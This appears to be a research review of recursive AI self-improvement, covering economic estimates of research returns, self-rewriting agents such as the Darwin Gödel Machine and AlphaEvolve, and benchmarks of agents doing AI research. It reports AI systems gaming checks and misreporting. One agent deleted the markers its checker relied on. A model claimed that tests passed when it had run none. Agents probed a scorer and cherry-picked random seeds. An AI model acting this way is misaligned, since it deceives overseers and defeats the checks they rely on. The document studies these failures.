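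Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did much of the groundwork for estimating r in software, and added statistical methods that allow for randomness in how ideas arrive. They estimate r at 0.83 for computer chess. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, summarises their software results as an r of about 1.25 across domains. Eth and Davidson (2025) built on such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought. They put r between 1 and 4 and concluded that AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

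The newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), measures output as the efficiency of running models. The paper argues that this efficiency matters because the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running models. The most direct evidence is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. With the effect of better hardware removed, the price drop implies that efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli pools this figure with three estimates from training and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

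| Source | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The lowest estimate is for chess, which also has the best output data, and this counts slightly against an explosion. Chess programs have ratings that go back many years, whereas for language models Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate and had to assume that progress was constant. But chess is a narrow game and a poor stand-in for AI research.

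Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their input measures. For language models, they counted papers in natural language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision. Their figures for OpenAI's staff and compute give an r of about 0.96, but this measure leaves out academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r again.

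It is also unclear whether other errors make estimates of r too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates come from a period when compute grew very fast, and some apparent software improvements may only have worked because of the extra chips. This would make the estimates too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning and better scaffolds, which makes them too low.

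In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means what software and compute together have recently produced in a year, but in the explosion software alone would have to produce it. Besides r, the model's inputs are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the penalty for working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software.

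The larger figure depends heavily on that last quantity. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of past progress, so software alone has to make six years' worth of its usual gains to match three years of total progress. If efficiency triples each year, that is a gain of about 700-fold. Matching ten years of total progress would take 20 years of software gains, or more than three billion-fold. Even if r is comfortably above 1, an efficiency gain that large may not be possible.

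### Experiments as a bottleneck

The basic equation includes only the chips that run the AI researchers. Real research also needs compute for experiments, K, and both amounts of compute stay fixed.

Amdahl's law is the simplest way to think about this. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, then

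overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes them instant, the project goes twice as fast. The earlier limit of twenty, for a researcher who spends 5% of the time choosing directions, follows from the same law with p = 0.95.

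Amdahl's law takes the recipe as fixed, which is too strict for research. A laboratory with ten times the labour would not run the same experiments and sit around waiting for them. It could design each one more carefully, look for bugs before using the chips, and try more ideas at small scale first. Economists describe how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, the constant-elasticity formula for total research input R is

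R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1 this becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, R = K^½ · L^½. Below 1 the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. Above 1 they are substitutes. With K fixed, extra labour has these effects:

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | none |
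| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The row for 0.5 matches the Amdahl example. The table also shows why a doubling of AI progress would imply a labour uplift well above two.

Under Cobb-Douglas, progress accelerates only if (labour share) × r > 1, because only labour's share of the weight feeds back into the loop. If labour and compute have equal weights, r has to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute's share is about two thirds, which would require r to exceed 3. Their central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, then gives an effective value of 0.63, which is below 1.

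If σ is below 1, research input hits a ceiling, and the rising difficulty of finding ideas eventually slows progress whatever r is. An explosion is then possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calls this implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

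### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from companies' behaviour. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated how strongly compute per employee followed relative prices. They found a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily make up for scarce chips.

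They then changed only K, replacing it with research compute divided by training compute, which is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can afford. Their reason was that researchers may need experiments near the size of the latest models, which keep growing, rather than compute as such. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Although compute had become cheaper, frontier-sized experiments had become more expensive, and companies had kept paying for them.

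I would not put much weight on either number.

Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In one of their own checks, where they price compute differently, the higher estimate also falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to make the inputs complements.

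### Replies to the bottleneck argument

A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but it does not rule out a large burst of progress. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about twelve days. The same passage quotes Epoch AI, which raises the compute bottleneck as an objection but concedes that a software explosion could run for some time before compute stops it, and that nobody has a good estimate of how long.

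Another reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, total research input doubles and the original condition on r applies again. This argument holds if experiments can stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that it fails if experiments have to match the frontier, because the efficiency gain also makes frontier training runs larger in effective compute, so the laboratory can't run more experiments than before.

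The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly make them more reliable. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this one-off gain does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests.

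Ho and Whitfill suggest settling some of this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Testing whether discoveries hold at the largest scale would be harder, since only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run.

### Progress that depends on scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress treat an improvement as a fixed multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Suppose instead that a method cuts compute by a factor of 2 at some small size, and that this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. At a thousand times the size the factor is 16, so a company that scales up that far gains eight times as much from the same idea as a university that stays at the small size.

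*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much past progress depended on scale. The researchers retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to frontier scale. According to Tadepalli, the innovations they could account for made training about 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of about 2,700 to this total, and scale-independent changes a factor of only 2.6. The large contributions came from the Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM design, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

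This contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues allowed for changes in how performance scales and judged that these changes contributed negligibly to progress. But they worked from published models, where better methods and larger training runs arrived together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could change one while holding the other fixed, so their evidence on this point is better, though they still had to extrapolate to models too large for them to train.

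If chips are fixed, the implications depend on what exactly stops. A laboratory that already trains enormous models can still benefit from a new scale-dependent method at the size it has. It loses the further gains that old methods would have delivered at the next size up. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

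C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms have their full effect until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. Measured progress would have looked healthy while T was growing and would have stopped once T stopped growing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same issue for the estimates behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assume that progress does not depend on scale. The scale at which progress is measured can determine whether r is above or below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report the Gundlach results as annual gains of about 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, r is about 1.07 using the frontier figure and about 0.47 using the small-scale figure.

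Finding better algorithms may also require a lot of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues likewise expect that limits on compute would make efficiency gains harder to discover and to use.

Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found scale-dependent methods because they were scaling up. A company that expected ten times the chips next year had little reason to look for methods that do more with the chips it had. If the number of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have good reason to look for them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is sensible, but it is still a guess about what a different search would find, whereas the historical gains at scale are documented.

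### Models without full automation

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research, so it is awkward to use while people still do some of it. Two papers from autumn 2026 derive conditions for that earlier period.

Tadepalli divides research into tasks and keeps some of them for people at every stage. Efficiency, which determines how much AI labour the chips supply, and capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, now both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks limit research, much like in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, automating half of them caps research at about 6 times what people manage alone, and automating 90% raises the cap to roughly 370 times. Improving only capability also fails, because it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

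To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every research task up to a given length. On the fitted distribution of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, while the return for efficiency is 1.07. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, and the growth model leaves out experiment compute. More usefully, efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about its growth matters more than all the other inputs combined.

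Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply the return to research, which they put at about 1, by the gain in capability from better algorithms and by the extra research effort that more capable AI provides. On their figures, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by 15% for the loop to accelerate. They compare this with a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% a point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

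By their estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. They also warn that crossing the threshold might produce only a brief acceleration. If AI speeds up one part of training but not another, the slower part comes to account for most of the training cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can at best become twice as fast.

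## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

The growth models describe self-improvement with a few exponents. In experiments with small programs that edit their own code, researchers can instead follow each step of the loop and see where improvement stalls.

### From proof to trial

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most rigorous design for a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine. The machine works on a task and also searches for mathematical proofs about its own code. It rewrites the code when it finds a proof that a particular change would raise its expected utility (roughly, how well it can expect to do at the task). It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who built mathematical statements that refer to themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a self-rewriting program of this kind until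 language-model agents arrived, and those agents don't use the proofs.

Useful proofs that a change will improve a program are extremely hard to construct. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect of even this seemingly obvious improvement depends on how the underlying model was trained. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, and no theorem covers how a neural network will react to a new tool.

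Later systems therefore replace the proof with a trial. Most of them follow some version of this algorithm:

1. Start an archive with one working program and its score.
2. Pick a program from the archive, usually favouring high scores.
3. Have a language model propose a change to it.
4. Run the changed program and score it automatically.
5. Add it to the archive if it is good enough, then go back to step 2.

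Tests of a rewritten program cover only the cases someone thought to include, unlike a proof, which covers every case its assumptions allow. A system that relies on tests also regularly produces bad versions of itself, so it needs a way to recover from them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues applied the algorithm to a coding agent, which writes and repairs software. The agent's own source code is software, so improving itself is also a coding task. It could edit its tools, prompts and workflow, all written in Python. The weights of its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, as did the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the logs of failed tasks and suggested one improvement at a time for the agent to carry out.

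The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few descendants. If an agent solves a share α of the tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.05 after it has nine working children. An agent that solves only 20% of the tasks and has no children has almost the same weight, 0.047. This gives weak agents some chance of becoming parents, in case they contain an idea that proves useful later.

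The first agent had one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. After 80 rounds, with one new agent per round, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. This was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but below the best closed ones. The improvements were mostly practical, such as viewing selected lines, replacing an exact piece of text, and making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

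On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the difference is probably due to luck, since picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours those that happened to do well on these tasks. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, because it also comes from tasks used in the search.

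Some of the improvements carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original Claude model, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini on either Claude model instead, it beat the first agent by only about one point. They treat both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second result hardly supports that.

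### How much of the gain was recursive

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

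The third row is the most informative about recursive self-improvement. In that version, the agents get better at coding tasks, but the original agent still makes all the changes. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two thirds of the full system's 30. The other 11 points came from letting improved agents make the changes.

This comparison is not a full swap test. Both versions ran for 80 rounds, but running the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. Nobody knows what score the cheaper version would have reached with another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system more than once only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A gap of 10 or 11 points is therefore probably not just luck, but it does not show that the advantage grows from one generation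 to the next.

The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct sign of whether agents became better at making improvements. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the first agent made every change. However, it was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did modify themselves. Self-modification evidently helps only when the system can abandon a bad line of descent. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the final agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate gains would not have produced that agent.

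### Gaming the checks

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to try to remove a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any of them.

To detect when the model imitated a tool call, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a call. The agent was instructed to leave the markers alone, and it could score up to 2 points.

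One agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers the checker used to detect false tool calls, so the false calls continued undetected. The best agent that had made real progress scored 1.67, so a system that kept only its highest scorer would have kept the agent that had disabled the check. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because selection favours whatever raises the score.

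Agents gamed the check more often when they could read the checking code, but the successful cheat happened while the code was hidden. The main SWE-bench experiment carried a similar risk, because o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no hard-coded answers. Inspecting 80 small programs this way is feasible, but inspecting a laboratory's entire codebase would be much harder.

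### AlphaEvolve and Google's own training

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses the same loop to improve other programs. An engineer marks the blocks of code it may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then shows earlier programs and their scores to two Gemini models (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The faster model supplies many candidates, and the stronger one occasionally supplies better ones. Small tests filter out most failing candidates before the larger tests, which can take on the order of 100 hours of computing per candidate.

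FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small model and did not benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve evolves programs of hundreds of lines from thousands of samples, and it benefits from better models. Better models can therefore make this kind of search more productive, which a recursive loop requires.

Google has used the results in its own systems, with very different effects on a single component and on the whole.

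| What AlphaEvolve changed | Effect on the component | Effect on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Code that divides up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | 23% faster on average | Training time 1% shorter |
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Better packing of jobs | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Attention code for a model in large-scale use | 32% faster | Not reported |
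| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Not reported; later design software found the same saving |

The first row is another case of Amdahl's law. Multiplication code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. For that to shorten training by 1%, the code must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have cut training time by only about 5%.

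Cutting training time by 1% saves a lot of money because compute is expensive, but it speeds up a self-improvement loop only slightly. Halving training time would take about 69 such cuts. If software efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier examples, ordinary progress produces a 1% saving about every three days.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning this code used to take several months and now takes days, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks. The time saved may matter more than the 1% gain if engineers can now tune ten such components instead of one.

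Gemini helped speed up the training of future Gemini models, which closes the loop. But faster training makes a model cheaper to train, and the model gets better at proposing code only if the company spends the savings on more training or more experiments. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months. Within a run, AlphaEvolve does improve one part of its own process by evolving some of the instructions in its prompts. Results on a matrix multiplication problem were worse when the researchers turned this off.

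A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of the company's AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This speedup applies to a whole training run and is far larger than the 1% for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their code. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

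Deployment at this level is still unusual. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve with several similar systems and finds that it is the only one to report use in production. Most of these systems test their candidates in simulators or other test software. The search method is easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

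### Successors and autoresearch

Several newer systems change parts of the loop that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This suits recursive improvement better, because a mediocre coder that produces excellent successors is more useful than a good coder that produces poor ones. Live-SWE-Agent modifies itself while working on a task, mainly by building new tools, so it needs no separate period of evolution.

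The best-known experiment of 2026 is much simpler. In March, Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which gives an agent the code for training a small language model on a single chip. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if the new model predicts unseen text better. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. A person writes a page of instructions on what to explore and can then leave the agent running overnight.

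According to a VentureBeat report relayed by Verdent, an AI coding company, the agent in Karpathy's own two-day run carried out about 700 experiments and kept 20 improvements. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. On average, each successful change made training about 0.6% faster. The gain is for a whole training run, though the run is tiny by frontier standards.

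With so many attempts, some apparent improvements are bound to be luck. If one useless change in forty happened to look better in its five-minute run, 700 useless changes would produce about 17 apparent improvements. The faster GPT-2 time is stronger evidence than the five-minute scores because it suggests at least some of the changes helped in a longer run.

The short runs limit what the agent can find. *Auto-research*, a blog post by adlrocha, explains that the agent tunes the code to whatever a particular chip can do in five minutes, so the results don't transfer from one machine to another. A method that helps only after a week of training would look useless. Much past progress came from methods that help more at large scale, and this kind of search is poorly suited to finding them.

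Autoresearch automates part of AI research, but it is not recursive because the small model never becomes the agent that runs the experiments. After 700 experiments, the training code is better but the agent is no better at research. Autoresearch also has no archive and accepts only immediate gains, like the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always branched from its best agent and scored about 10 points lower than the full version.

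### Limits set by the model and the evaluator

All these systems depend on a language model that the loop itself does not improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine can give Claude 3.5 Sonnet better tools and more attempts, but it can't make the model reason better. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make some of these additions unnecessary. The agent could also rewrite the code that trains its own model, but they did not try this because of the cost and complexity. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve finds, which would also improve the next AlphaEvolve. Either step would make the loop much more like the one in the growth models, but each cycle would take far longer than editing a Python file.

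The evaluator is a harder limit. Chen and colleagues rank ways to check an improvement from strongest (formal proof) to weakest (a model's opinion of its own work), and find that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use the strongest checks. They cite an influential result that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, repeated revision mainly improved fluency and style, while gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent.

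Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes the computer scientist Zitong Yang, who calls verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". Yang adds that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Writing a good evaluator can also be a research project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Counting only the hours that such a system runs unattended omits this human work.

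### Loss of diversity and model collapse

A search can also run out of different things to try if every new program descends from the current best one, because the archive soon fills with near-copies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard remedies that AlphaEvolve draws on. An island model evolves several separate populations and occasionally moves programs between them. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program doesn't have to beat a long one to survive.

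When a model trains on its own output, the corresponding problem is model collapse, in which information is lost from the weights. Suppose a model writes an unusual kind of sentence once in every thousand samples on average, and its successor learns from a thousand samples. The chance that none of them contains that kind of sentence is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. If it does appear, it may by chance appear more or less often than before, and its frequency can shift again in the next generation. Rare patterns disappear one after another, and further training on the model's own output doesn't bring them back.

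An automatic checker can reject wrong answers, but it can't restore a kind of answer that the model has stopped producing. It may even speed up the loss of variety, because the answers that pass most often are the ones the model already found easy. New data from outside can restore the missing kinds of answer, as long as someone keeps supplying it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and autoresearch all avoid model collapse because none of them trains its own model on its own output. If Google trains Gemini on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, the risk returns in a milder form, because the programs would come with scores from real tests and so would contain some information that Gemini did not already have.

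### How open-ended the search is

Zhang and colleagues' system is bounded in the survey's sense, because its tasks are fixed and its score can't exceed 100%. They call it open-ended because its archive keeps branching. The experiment is good evidence that a program can usefully change the part of itself that makes the changes. It can't show whether the gains would continue for a thousand rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether even a somewhat longer run would help. Testing for unlimited improvement would require tasks that get harder as the agent gets better, and a reliable way to score them.

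Fully recursive self-improvement would also require letting the system edit the search itself, including how it chooses which versions to modify and which to keep. Hyperagents, a successor from 2026, moves in this direction by letting the system edit the procedure that modifies the agent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this produced gains in several domains.

Testing whether a change to the search procedure is an improvement takes a long time. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test a new editing tool by running the agent on 60 tasks, for about $350. To test a new rule for choosing parent agents, it would have to run a whole search under that rule, which would cost about $22,000 and take two weeks. Testing 80 rules one after another would cost about $1.8 million and take three years.

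## Tests of AI agents on AI research tasks

Most experiments with self-rewriting programs compare one version of a program with another. To measure how much of a researcher's work an agent could take over, evaluators also need people to attempt the same tasks. In 2026 agents did better than people on tasks for which evaluators had set the starting code, goal and scoring method in advance, but failed when given only a research question.

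### Short and long budgets

METR released RE-Bench in 2024, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems, each with a score that human experts and agents try to raise. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

METR (2026) explains this pattern with an "apple-picking model", in which improvements are like apples and an agent can pick only certain kinds. The agent finds these quickly and cheaply and then runs out, while a person keeps finding more. Running the agent a second time adds little because it mostly finds the same improvements again.

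Agents have since become much better at these seven tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's logs to list how often each model passed. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, passed about 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and its successor, Opus 4.6, 97%. RE-Bench is therefore close to saturated. But a model passes by reaching a threshold that METR derived from how long people take to reach a given score, so a 97% pass rate doesn't show whether people given a month would still outscore the agents.

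### Making training code faster

Anthropic has a similar test that it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

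This does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast, because the multiple depends on how much waste the starting code contains. A program that uses 1% of a chip's capacity could run up to 100 times as fast, but companies that spend huge sums on training have already removed much of the waste from their code. Amdahl's law also limits the effect on a whole training run, as it did for AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training code.

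Anthropic itself makes the first of these points and considers it more informative to compare the models with each other and with a person. The rise from 3 to 52 times on identical code is a large improvement. The comparison with a person is weaker, because it stops at eight hours, and in RE-Bench people pulled ahead only when given more time. To reach 52 times, though, a person would need almost three fourfold gains in a row, on code that gets harder to improve after each one.

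The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives agents a much less wasteful starting point. Contestants train a language model about the size of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips, as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR then gave agents the latest code and up to $10,000 for each five-day run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code.

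These are different models from the one that achieved 52 times, but the difference in starting code probably matters much more. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two newer models, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The best idea was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying how long each training step took.

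METR uses these runs to estimate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent would achieve more. The estimate depends heavily on the cost of human work. METR's central figure for that cost, $2,500 for each 1% gain, comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's rough estimates of the effort behind each change.

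| Assumed cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Agents can beat the human record if they have enough chips. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and restricts changes mostly to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights. They cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours. Even at $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $35,000. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records in the main contest. Prime Intellect used idle chips, so trying everything was reasonable, but it is a poor strategy when computing for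 experiments is scarce.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In a project from April 2026, agents also had to come up with the methods. The problem was whether a weak model can train a stronger one to do better than the weak model does. This is a small-scale version of a problem in AI safety, where people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two open models from the Qwen family, one with about eight times as many weights as the other. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

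gap recovered = (result with the weak teacher − weak teacher's own result) / (result with correct answers − weak teacher's own result)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% when it trains on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and the model and computing cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two people worked eight-hour days at the $150 an hour METR assumes for the speedrun, their time cost about $16,800. For roughly the same money, the agents had the advantage of working about seven times as many hours. They could also invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones.

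People still chose the problem, built the datasets, wrote the scoring rule and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people did. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single, objective measure of success.

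The agents also exploited that measure. They could submit as many times as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. Others trained the same model with many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but a method developed without cheating can also overfit to a test after being scored on it hundreds of times.

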